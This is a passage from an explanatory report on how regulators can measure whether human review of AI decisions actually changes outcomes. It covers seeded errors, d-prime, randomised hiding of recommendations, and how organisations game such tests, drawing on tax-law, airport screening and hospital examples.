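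These reviews were meaningful, even though the employer didn't care whether they were. Hand's distinction supports this, because the employer's motive was poor but the recruiter did the work. The reviews weren't a sham under the English definition either, since she didn't intend to mislead anyone. A regulator that treated her decisions as automated because of the manager's remarks would give the applicants extra rights, but it would be wrong about how the decisions were made.

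But her sincerity would not help the applicants if the manager noticed the three interviews and cancelled them. The employer also has little reason to protect the arrangement. When 400 applications arrive the next day, it will probably tell her to speed up or give the work to someone who approves them faster. The manager's remarks are therefore a good reason to investigate the rest of the company's sign-offs, even if hers are genuine.

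Conversely, an employer may give reviewers enough time, protect those who disagree and sincerely want them to catch mistakes, while one recruiter secretly approves her whole queue without checking it. The employer's good purpose may be a reason not to punish it, but the applicants in that queue still had no review.

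## How can a regulator measure whether review changes outcomes?

A regulator can compare an organisation's final decisions with the ones its AI system would have made alone. This measures how much review changes decisions, much as part (A) of the economic substance test requires that a deal change the taxpayer's position in a meaningful way. The regulator also has to check whether the changes were improvements, because a reviewer who overturned decisions at random would change many of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

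Counting how often reviewers change the AI's recommendation is usually easy if the software stores each recommendation with the final decision. Finding out which changes were improvements is much harder.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a lender's model recommends approving or refusing each of 10,000 loan applications and is wrong on 500 of them. Two reviewers, Amy and Ben, separately check all 10,000, and each overrides the model 50 times. Amy is right on 3 of her overrides and Ben on 40.

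| | Amy | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 500 | 3 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations overturned, out of 9,500 | 47 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Detection rate | 0.6% | 8% |
| False override rate | 0.49% | 0.11% |
| d′ | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 544 | 470 |

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by all 10,000 applications, and it is the same for both reviewers. The detection rate is the number of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrected, divided by all 500 wrong ones. Amy's detection rate of 0.6% is about what chance would give, because one recommendation in 20 is wrong and 50 applications picked at random would include two or three errors. The false override rate is the number of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturned, divided by all 9,500 correct ones.

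Amy and Ben changed the same number of decisions. Compared with using the model alone, Amy's changes left the lender with 44 more wrong decisions, while Ben's left it with 30 fewer.

Neither the detection rate nor the false override rate is enough by itself. Someone who overrode every recommendation would have a perfect detection rate, and someone who never overrode anything would have no false overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only the caught errors "rewards suspicion". It combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

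d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

The theory assumes that each application gives the reviewer an impression of how doubtful the recommendation is. Wrong recommendations seem more doubtful on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer overrides any that seem more doubtful than a personal threshold. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For Ben, z(8%) is −1.41 and z(0.11%) is −3.07, so the difference, d′, is about 1.67. For Amy, the values are −2.51 and −2.58, so d′ is about 0.07. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

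Ben can evidently tell them apart, yet he misses 92% of the errors because his threshold for overriding is very high. The best threshold depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an error is five times as bad as a false override, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* implies that Ben should override about 740 applications. He would then catch just over half of the errors but also make nearly 490 false overrides. These figures rely on the bell curve and are only rough, but they can help the regulator choose a remedy. If it knew only that Ben caught 8% of the errors, it might order more training for him, when the real cause could be a manager who reprimands him for every override.

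A low override rate, like a high approval rate, proves nothing by itself. A perfect reviewer would also have overridden 0.5% of recommendations if the model had been wrong on only 50 applications. But once the regulator knows how often the model is wrong, it can use the override rate to calculate the highest possible detection rate. Amy and Ben each overrode 50 recommendations, so neither can have corrected more than 50 of the model's 500 errors, or 10%.

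Many real reviewers may be closer to Amy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' bail decisions with what an algorithm would have decided. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average for the whole court would have hidden these judges, which is a good reason to measure reviewers individually.

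### Planting errors

The example assumes that somebody knows which 500 recommendations were wrong, but a real lender doesn't, or it would have corrected them. One way round this is to add cases with recommendations known to be wrong, called seeded errors, to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

Suppose the lender plants 60 errors and Amy catches none. If her true detection rate were 5%, the chance of missing all 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and at any higher rate it would be lower still. The regulator can therefore be about 95% confident that her detection rate is below 5%. With only ten planted errors, the limit would be about 26%, which is too loose to be of much use. When a reviewer catches none, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick estimate of the limit.

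Ben, who catches 8% of errors, would miss all 60 seeded errors less than 1% of the time. But if he caught five, his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. So 60 seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but too few to rank reviewers who catch some.

The queue also needs cases where the recommendation is known to be correct, or the lender can't calculate a false override rate. Some of these correct recommendations should look surprising, so that reviewers can't score well by overriding whatever seems odd.

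The result depends heavily on which errors the lender chooses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Some of the faulty code still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these "silent" faults, but the share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the choice of task could strongly affect the score. A regulator should therefore ask where the seeded errors came from, and prefer mistakes that the system has really made. Even those are a biased sample, because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

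Timing matters too. Participants caught a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that an obvious failure makes people alert for only a short time. If a lender tells Ben straight away that he has missed a seeded error, it shouldn't put the next one a few applications later and treat the result as typical.

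Sometimes an organisation's accidental errors can serve the same purpose as planted ones. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline to study overrides. The errors were realistic because they occurred in real cases, but they also affected real children, so nobody would plant them on purpose.

### False weapons in airport baggage

Airports have far more experience with planted errors than any organisation that reviews AI decisions. The idea is older than airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

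The airport version is called threat image projection. While a screener looks at an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags, both to measure screeners' performance and to counter the tendency to miss rare items.

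In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They first examined how many images a dependable score requires. With about 100 per screener, around 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was luck. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 80% for anything with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the period. The number rose over time because screeners were finding nearly every image, and people who all score close to the maximum are hard to rank.

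They also compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which the airport had sent people through security with real prohibited items nearly 1,200 times. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But they found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images will probably miss more than 10% of real items. Reviewers at a lender will likely also catch a larger share of seeded errors than of real ones. Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or following one reviewer over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

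Planted images can be easier to spot because some look artificial, as when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found such flaws in about one image in six. The flaws made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them, screeners at the airport studied would have missed 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%. A lender that plants test applications would have to check them for similar flaws, such as an old date or a missing attachment.

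Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ because the airport had no usable record of false alarms. A lender can measure false alarms by planting correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. But its task is harder in another way, because experts can disagree about whether an applicant is a good risk, while everyone agrees on whether a bag contains a gun.

### Keeping planted errors away from real people

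At the airport, a planted image barely affects the passenger. Once the screener raises the alarm, the system removes the false threat and the screener has to examine the bag again. A lender can't simply copy this, because if it changed the recommendation on a real application and Amy missed the change, the applicant would get the wrong decision.

Using closed or invented applications as seeded files avoids most of the danger. A closed file in which the model made a confirmed mistake is the better choice, once the lender has removed anything that identifies the applicant. The software should prevent a decision on a seeded file from triggering a letter, a transfer of money or an entry in a credit record. Somebody outside the review team should hold the list of seeded files and check every day that none has been processed as a real application. The lender also has to keep these decisions out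 of its statistics and the data it uses to retrain the model. The ICO warns in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, that reviewers' mistakes can otherwise introduce errors into the AI system's future decisions.

Sometimes the test has to use a live application, for instance because reviewers normally phone the applicant. The lender should then discard the first decision and give the file, with the AI's genuine recommendation, to a different reviewer. The applicant waits longer, so this is suitable only where a day's delay does no harm.

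Even when seeded files are harmless, reviewing 60 of them at seven minutes each takes seven hours that would otherwise go to real applicants, unless the employer lowers the reviewer's target to compensate. In an emergency ward, a doctor might spend that time on an invented patient while a real one waits, so it would be better to run the test as a separate simulation, even though people behave differently in simulations.

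### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeded errors work only if everyone would agree that the recommendation is wrong, as when a system recommends an unlicensed applicant for a nursing job. They don't work for a low "adaptability" score, because nobody can say what the score should have been. The lender has a related problem with every refusal, since an applicant who doesn't get the loan has no chance to repay it or default.

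When there is no correct answer to compare against, a regulator can use the judgement of an independent panel instead. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which a second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, from parallel checks, in which both people judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. Only parallel checks are suitable for measurement, and the panel shouldn't see the model's recommendation either.

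A panel could examine Ben's 50 overrides and a random 500 of the 9,950 recommendations he accepted, rather than all 10,000 applications. If it agreed with 40 of the overrides and found 23 errors among the 500, the lender could estimate that Ben had let through about 458 errors and caught 40, a detection rate of about 8%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate would be between roughly 6% and 12%. The overrides are the most informative part. In a sample of the same size from Amy's accepted recommendations, the panel would find about 25 errors, close to Ben's 23, but it would agree with only three of her overrides.

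With three panellists and 20 minutes per case, this would take 550 hours. The panel could also have the same biases as the model, in which case it would confirm the model's mistakes. The EDPS points out that sampling in general comes too late for people whose cases have already been decided, and doesn't help people outside the sample. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

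Measuring a score's influence on reviewers is easier than measuring whether their decisions are correct, because nobody has to know who should have got the job. The recruiter's employer could show each of a set of closed applications to some recruiters with a score of 31 and to others with a score of 81. If recruiters reject most of the applicants when the score is 31 but interview the same people when it is 81, the score is determining the decision. The ICO suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. But a reviewer who ignored every score would pass this kind of test even if her own judgement was poor.

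A lender can also ask reviewers to record a judgement before they see the model's recommendation. Judging first improves accuracy in only some tasks, but the record is useful for measurement either way. Suppose Amy's first judgement differs from the model's on 800 applications, and she overrides the model on only 50 of them and accepts its recommendation on the other 750. This doesn't prove she was wrong to accept, because the model is usually right. But any error she noticed and then let through must be among those 750, so a panel should look there. The method roughly doubles the thinking each case requires, and a hurried reviewer may enter anything just to see the recommendation. Asking for a first judgement on one in 20 applications, chosen at random, would limit the extra work.

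### Hiding the AI's output at random

The most rigorous method is to hide the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and compare the results with those of the other cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person can be released on a signed promise to return to court or must post cash bail. An algorithm assessed the risk that the person would miss a court date or commit another crime, and the judge saw its recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases.

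The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and just under 76% when the judge had, according to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' earlier preprint. An inspector with only the ordinary records would have seen the judge agree with the algorithm about three times out of four, and might have attributed most of those decisions to the algorithm. The lottery shows that the algorithm changed only about one decision in 18. This comparison answers the Chamber of Commerce's complaint in Colorado that a match between output and outcome doesn't prove influence. It would also expose a reviewer whose agreement rose from 70% to 99% once the recommendation appeared.

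The lottery also helps with missing outcomes. Suppose the lender randomly hides the recommendation in 5,000 applications and shows it in another 5,000. Both groups will then contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan. If reviewers who saw the recommendation made 3,200 loans that borrowers repaid, and reviewers who didn't see it made 3,100, then those who saw it wrongly refused about 100 fewer people. The lender can work out this difference without knowing how many good applicants either group refused, and it can count the defaults in each group directly.

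In Dane County, seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data and present the results as an illustration of the method. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and similarly found that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges have far more independence than a recruiter with 72 seconds per application, so we can infer little about such a recruiter from these results.

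The lottery directly shows whether the AI helps the reviewer. A regulator mostly wants to know whether the reviewer improves on the AI, and the lottery gives only a range for that, because if the model recommends a loan and Ben refuses it, nobody will learn whether the model was right. The range narrows when reviewers seldom disagree with the AI, but it may still include both improvement and harm. For example, a reviewer who changes 0.5% of decisions can't move the error rate by more than half a percentage point in either direction.

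The organisation also needs thousands of cases, reviewers who can decide without the AI, and time to wait for outcomes, which can take years for a loan. The recruiter could not review 400 applications a shift without scores, so her employer would have to give her more time for the cases in the lottery. Those cases would then be a poor guide to how she normally works.

### What ordinary records can show

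Logs are the easiest evidence to collect, and they cover every decision. They can prove that nobody had time to review a case, as with Cigna's batches of denials, but they are weaker evidence that a review worked. In the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code. Typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate did not distinguish success from failure. If anything, those who succeeded spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so software that counts clicks as a sign of attention would have rated them lower.

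Asking the reviewers would not have helped much either. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A form on which the recruiter certifies that she is satisfied with each decision would therefore be weak evidence that her review catches faults.

If the organisation knows how cases turned out, it can get more from its records. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether people know something that the data available to an algorithm leaves out. They tried it on emergency doctors who had to decide whether to admit patients with internal bleeding:

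1. Find pairs of patients who look almost identical in the data that the standard risk score uses.
2. Swap the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeat this many times to create many artificial sets of decisions.
3. Check whether the real decisions fit what the patients turned out to need better than the artificial ones do.

The doctors' real decisions did clearly better than the swapped ones. Swapping would have made little difference if the doctors had relied only on the same data as the score, so they were using information that the score lacked. A test that only compared accuracy would have missed this, because the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The method needs no planted cases or lottery, but it needs reliable outcomes and enough patients who closely resemble each other.

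A reviewer can know more than the model and still not change a decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. The model estimates an applicant's risk at 4%, and Ben notices something in the file that raises it to 10%. He has added information, but the lender makes the loan either way because 10% is still below the threshold. Shah, Mandal and Azhar argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) that a review has value only to the extent that it moves cases across such a threshold.

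One study tested whether radiologists who knew more than a model also improved more decisions. It used five radiologists, five conditions and 500 chest X-rays, and treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. Radiologists who knew more did tend to improve more decisions when both kinds of mistake counted equally. With the same radiologists and X-rays, the link disappeared when a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed illness. In 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the radiologist's opinion had an estimated value of zero because it never justified a different decision. An organisation could therefore hire excellent reviewers and still make their work pointless by setting the threshold so that nothing they say could change the decision. A regulator should ask what a reviewer would have to find in a file for the decision to change.

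### Which method to use

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whether a review could have happened | Low | Thought leaves few traces |
| Seeded errors | Detection rate on known errors | Building realistic cases | Errors nobody has discovered yet |
| Independent panel | Whether overrides and approvals look right to experts | Many hours of skilled work | Prejudices that the panel shares |
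| Altered scores on closed files | How far the score drives the decision | Moderate | Whether the decision is any good |
| Judgement before the output | How often the reviewer gives way | More time per case | Careless first answers |
| Hiding the output at random | The AI's effect on decisions and outcomes | Thousands of cases and a long wait | Whether the reviewer improves on the AI |
| Matched pairs in old records | Whether reviewers know something the data omits | Low, if outcomes exist | Knowledge that changes no decision |

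A regulator could reasonably start with logs at every organization, because they cost little and quickly reveal the worst cases. A large lender can afford to add seeded errors and a panel. At a small employer that handles 40 requests for review a year, 60 seeded errors would outnumber the real cases, so it would make more sense for an independent reviewer to repeat all 40 reviews.

The regulator would still have to decide what result is good enough, because the laws on human review described earlier set no minimum detection rate. Ben's review is not nominal, since it spared 40 people a wrong decision and imposed one on only 10. But he corrected only 8% of the model's errors, and most of the people it misjudged would probably not call that a safeguard. Amy's review is easier to judge because it left the lender's applicants worse off.

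## How are substance tests gamed, and what limits the gaming?

People game a substance test by producing the evidence it requires with as little effort as possible. If a regulator required lenders to show an override rate of at least 0.5%, Amy would pass, even though her overrides did more harm than good. Tax advisers have had ninety years to practise gaming substance tests, so their methods suggest what to expect from organisations that want credit for human review.

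| Method in tax | Counterpart in human review | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a small real profit to an empty deal | Token overrides on trivial cases | Only predicted |
| Buying legal opinions as protection | Template or AI-written reasons | Templates documented, AI-written reasons predicted |
| Wrapping a scheme in ordinary steps | Filtering out cases before a human sees them | Documented, though not always as evasion |
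| Wrapping a scheme in ordinary steps | Relabelling a ranking as a summary | Only predicted |
| Hiring local directors | Reviewers with titles but no power | Documented in press reports |
| Renting offices | Leaving screens open to meet a minimum time | Predicted, with a documented parallel in remote work |

### A small profit and a few token overrides

In September 1992, the computer maker Compaq bought about $888 million of Royal Dutch Petroleum shares and sold them back roughly an hour later for $868 million. Owning the shares entitled it to a $22.5 million dividend, from which the Netherlands withheld $3.4 million in tax. Compaq used its loss on the shares to offset an unrelated gain and claimed a US credit for the Dutch tax.

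The Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost, which left Compaq with a loss of about $1.5 million before US tax, and refused the credit. In *Compaq Computer Corp. v. Commissioner* (2001), the Fifth Circuit excluded the Dutch tax, found a profit of about $1.9 million, and ruled for Compaq.

Section 7701(o), the 2010 statute on economic substance, made this harder. A possible profit now counts only if it is substantial in relation to the expected tax benefit, so a token profit is no longer enough. The statute doesn't define "substantial".

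An employer could copy the method by telling the recruiter to overturn four of her 400 decisions, all for applicants who have already withdrawn. There is no documented case of this, though Colorado's list of rebuttal evidence gives employers a motive. The remedy in section 7701(o) would work here too. If the system is wrong about one applicant in ten, a regulator should compare the four overrides with the 40 errors the recruiter could expect, and ignore any override that made no difference to anyone.

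Patel's lawyer added the appearance of risk rather than the appearance of profit. Real insurance spreads risk among many customers, so Patel's two insurers joined a pool with other small insurers and paid 51% of their premiums into it. The U.S. Tax Court found that they got much of the money back in less than a year. Two reviewers who countersign each other's batches without reading them would similarly create an appearance of scrutiny.

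### Opinions and reasons written to order

A tax opinion is a letter in which a law or accounting firm explains why a tax position should succeed and how confident the firm is. It doesn't bind a court, but it can protect the taxpayer from penalties, many of which don't apply to someone who relied in good faith on competent, independent advice.

The Baldwin brothers got opinions from Ernst & Young and the law firm Loeb & Loeb before the transactions, and from McKee Nelson, a law firm known for partnership tax, afterwards. In *Otay*, the U.S. Tax Court treated Ernst & Young's opinions as evidence against the plan. But it relied on all three firms' opinions to excuse the brothers from every penalty, because it considered such detailed advice evidence against negligence.

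Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Calls Out Yet Another Bullshit Tax Shelter* (2026) argues that the brothers must have known at some level that they were deducting money they had never spent, so their reliance on this advice may have been "more wink and nod than real". The court quoted a rule that advice from people who promote or implement a deal is hardly objective, but did not discuss whether the rule applied to Ernst & Young, whose plan the brothers had followed. In Patel's case, however, the court treated the lawyer who structured his insurers and drafted their policies as a promoter, so relying on him was no defence.

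Opinions also carry a risk for the client. Holland & Knight's *No $713 Million Deduction in Partnership Basis-Shifting Transaction* warns that a taxpayer who uses an opinion as a defence may have to disclose it and could lose the confidentiality of related legal advice.

Written reasons can make a sign-off look considered, because a paragraph under a recruiter's name suggests that she thought about the case, whoever wrote it. The use of templates is well documented. Canada's immigration department, for example, has used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, whose notes generator offers officers standard wording for refusals. The department says that officers still decide each application, and standard wording doesn't prove otherwise, since many refusals have the same cause.

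AI-written reasons are a greater concern because they don't have to look standard. A model could mention an applicant's last two jobs and explain the rejection fluently, while the recruiter only clicks "accept". No one has shown that employers do this to pass a legal test, but it would be easy to do and hard to detect from the text. A regulator would learn more from a log showing whether the explanation existed before the recruiter opened the application.

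### Ordinary steps around an artificial one

The final plan for Project Soy, Liberty Global's four-day restructuring, was the sixteenth version. The Tenth Circuit rejected the company's argument that the ordinary steps protected the whole project.

Filtering works similarly when an employer presents it as routine administration. If software removes 600 of 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reviews the remaining 400, the employer can truthfully say that she reviewed every application she received. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reported that 88% of surveyed employers believed their screening rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because the candidates didn't match the exact criteria. Most of these employers were probably trying to save time, not evade a law on human review, but the rejected candidates still weren't reviewed by a person.

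Employers might relabel rankings as summaries to use Colorado's exemption for tools that solely summarise, but this is still only a prediction because the exemption has not taken effect. An employer could remove the scores, list the candidates in the same order and describe the top ones as "highly relevant". The recruiter would still get the same advice.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring bias audits and notices for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that gives a human enough of a role can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

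### Directors and offices for hire

In a 1998 review for the British government, Andrew Edwards, a former Treasury official, reported that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 575 people, held perhaps 15,000 company directorships. A director of 1,000 companies who works 1,800 hours a year has less than two hours for each.

The European Commission tried to set a minimum standard for companies in its "Unshell" proposal of December 2021, which aimed to prevent tax avoidance through companies with little real activity, according to the Council of the EU (2025). The proposal worked in stages:

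1. A company came under closer scrutiny if most of its income was passive, such as interest or dividends, if much of its business crossed borders, and if it had outsourced its administration and main decisions.
2. It then had to report whether it had its own premises, an active bank account in the EU, and either a qualified local director or mostly local staff.
3. A company without these was presumed to be a shell, though it could produce evidence to rebut the presumption.

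The EU's Unshell proposal would have denied shell companies benefits under tax treaties and EU tax directives (Elvinger Hoss, *ATAD 3 / Unshell Directive proposal officially dropped!*, 2025). To avoid being classed as a shell, a company could rent premises, open a bank account and hire a director. The proposal tried to prevent this by requiring the director to use their authority actively and independently. But that raised the same question as *Wood v Holden* and *Laerstate*, of when a director really decides, which can't be settled by checking a bank statement.

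EU tax directives generally need every member state's agreement, and talks on the Unshell directive stalled over the substance criteria. In June 2024, following a German suggestion, the Commission proposed that countries exchange information about warning signs instead, as Agence Europe's *European Commission tries new approach to proposal on shell companies* reports. That also failed, and a June 2025 report to finance ministers ended the effort, citing overlap with existing disclosure rules, according to Mondaq's *ATAD 3 Unshell Directive proposal officially dropped*. Those rules already require advisers to report certain cross-border arrangements, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff expected governments to amend them to pursue Unshell's aims.

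In October 2025, the Commission listed Unshell among the proposals it intended to withdraw, in a document published by the Council of the EU. Its reasons for the whole list included lack of progress and potential burden. Unshell's failure shows how hard it is to agree on a checklist for substance. It doesn't prove that companies would have gamed the tests, since no government ever applied them.

The closest counterpart to a hired director in human review is a reviewer with a title but no power. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a 20-day stay, that leaves less than five hours of discretion. Former staff said employees who departed from the prediction risked discipline or dismissal. The company said the tool was a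 guide and did not make coverage decisions.

A reviewer can leave a screen open to pass a substance test, just as a company can rent an office to pass one. If a regulator required reviewers to keep each application open for at least 60 seconds, the recruiter, who already averages 72, could pass without reading anything. Her employer could help by disabling the "approve" button for the first minute. There is no documented case of this in AI review, but remote workers have done something similar. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity.

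### Hospital checks that staff recorded but did not make

Hospitals provide better evidence of the gap between records and practice, because researchers have watched operations in person. In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations on children. The hospital's records showed that in every case staff had completed the part of the safety checklist due before the first cut. The observers never saw staff complete all 13 items, and the average was four.

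These staff may have treated the form as one task and ticked it once they had done the items they thought important, without meaning to deceive anyone. But a manager who read only the records would have believed the checklist was working perfectly. The true figure may have been even lower than four, since people tend to be more careful when someone is watching.

False records may help explain why surgical checklists worked better in some studies than in others. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals around the world and reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where reported use was high, and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, so false records are only one possible explanation.

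Nurses' double-checks of medicines are even closer to human review of AI. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares the answer, much as an AI system shows the recruiter its score. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, including 3,563 for which hospital policy required a double-check:

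| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1% |
| Checked after being primed | 3,296 | 93% |
| Made an incomplete check or none | 231 | 6% |

The hospital's required double-checks made no significant difference to the number of errors. Where the check was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were about 29% lower for those doses. This doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better, because nurses chose when to make them. Counting second signatures would have given this hospital a score of well over 90%, even though only one dose in a hundred got the independent check that safety guidance usually recommends.

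### Penalties that allow no good-faith excuse

Congress reduced the value of tax opinions when it wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute. A taxpayer who loses a tax benefit for lack of economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment, and good faith is no defence. The rate rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. In theory, taxpayers therefore have less reason to buy an opinion as protection and more reason to disclose the transaction.

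| Case | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Patel*, 2013 | 20%, for negligence | The tax authority lost the economic substance penalty because its agent lacked proper supervisory approval |
| *Patel*, 2014 and 2015 | 40% | The Patels had not disclosed the relevant facts |
| *Patel*, 2016 | 20% | The tax authority gave up the higher rate |
| *Otay* | None | The older penalties allowed a good-faith excuse |
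| *Liberty Global* | None | The tax authority did not ask for one |

For 2014 and 2015, a 40% penalty would cost the Patels about $192,000 more than a 20% penalty, if the higher rate applies to the whole underpayment. The U.S. Tax Court noted that their returns did not disclose the pooling arrangement, how the parties set the premiums, or that the money went from Patel to his own family. Disclosure need not cover every fact, but it must offer more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes", a phrase the court took from an earlier case.

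*Otay* came out differently partly because the Baldwins' transactions predated the 2010 statute. The court found their claim exaggerated enough for a 40% penalty under an older rule but accepted their excuse. The same three opinions would not have protected them from the newer penalty.

*Liberty Global* is a poor test of the penalties because they are a percentage of unpaid tax, and the company had already paid the tax and was suing for a refund. The Tenth Circuit's opinion mentions no penalty, and the law firm Covington confirms that the tax authority asserted none. Covington does expect the tax authority's win to encourage officials to use penalties more often.

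Tax officials have so far rarely used the economic substance penalty, and even a severe penalty deters less if taxpayers don't expect officials to apply it. In 2022, the tax authority removed a requirement for executive approval to encourage the penalty's use, but it then lost experienced staff. In December 2025, the law firm Proskauer reported that officials had dropped the penalty in several cases that year because of procedural mistakes or new facts.

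The procedural mistake in *Patel* involved the written approval that a tax official must get from a supervisor before imposing many penalties. In *Computer Sciences Corporation*, a U.S. Tax Court case, the company conceded that a supervisor had signed four documents on time, but argued that he had not made a reasoned decision because he had overlooked a possible defence. The court had already declined a similar inquiry in *Belair Woods* (2020), when it refused to require that an approval show how thoroughly the supervisor had reviewed the penalty. A court that examines the substance behind a taxpayer's paperwork can therefore accept a tax official's signature without asking what review preceded it.

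A regulator of AI decisions could adopt the same two penalty rates. An employer would pay a smaller penalty for nominal reviews if it had reported its daily review target, the share of applications its software removed and how often reviewers changed the result. It could not avoid the penalty by producing a letter in which a consultant called the process meaningful.

The burden would fall partly on honest employers. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) points out that taxpayers can't easily predict which transactions officials will challenge, and suggests disclosing doubtful ones as a precaution. If every employer did that, Colorado's additional 0.4 of an employee would have many disclosures to review. A penalty that allows no excuses is also unfair to an employer whose recruiter secretly clicks through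 her queue despite good training and enough time. It is easier to justify for choices the employer controls, such as a target of 400 applications a shift.

### Judging the whole chain

Under section 7701(o), a "transaction" can include a series of transactions, so the Tenth Circuit could judge Project Soy as a whole. Liberty Global strengthened the case for doing so by admitting that it would probably not have taken the first three steps without planning the fourth. Judge Eid dissented and would have examined each step separately.

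Following the whole chain of human review means starting with everyone who applied. Take the employer whose software removes 600 of 1,000 applications. Suppose the recruiter changes the AI's recommendation for 20 of the 400 applicants she sees, and her manager later reverses 15 of those changes. The employer could report an override rate of 5%, but human review changed the result for only five of the 1,000 applicants, or 0.5%. It could not have helped the 600 whose applications nobody saw.

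This approach exposes filtering, relabelling and powerless reviewers without needing a separate rule for each. It is hard, though, to decide where the chain begins. A nursing licence requirement and an advertisement that only some people receive also narrow the pool before the recruiter sees it. If a regulator counted every such step, almost no employer could show that a human had reviewed everyone. A reasonable boundary would include any step where software judges an individual's suitability and exclude fixed requirements that a person set and anyone can check.

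A regulator that looks only at the whole chain of decisions can also miss empty reviews within it. A company with an excellent review process for senior posts could use its good average to conceal empty reviews for warehouse jobs. For a similar reason, tax courts sometimes isolate the step that produced the tax benefit. A regulator needs figures for the whole chain and for each type of decision within it.

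### Who must prove it, and who knows when the test is coming

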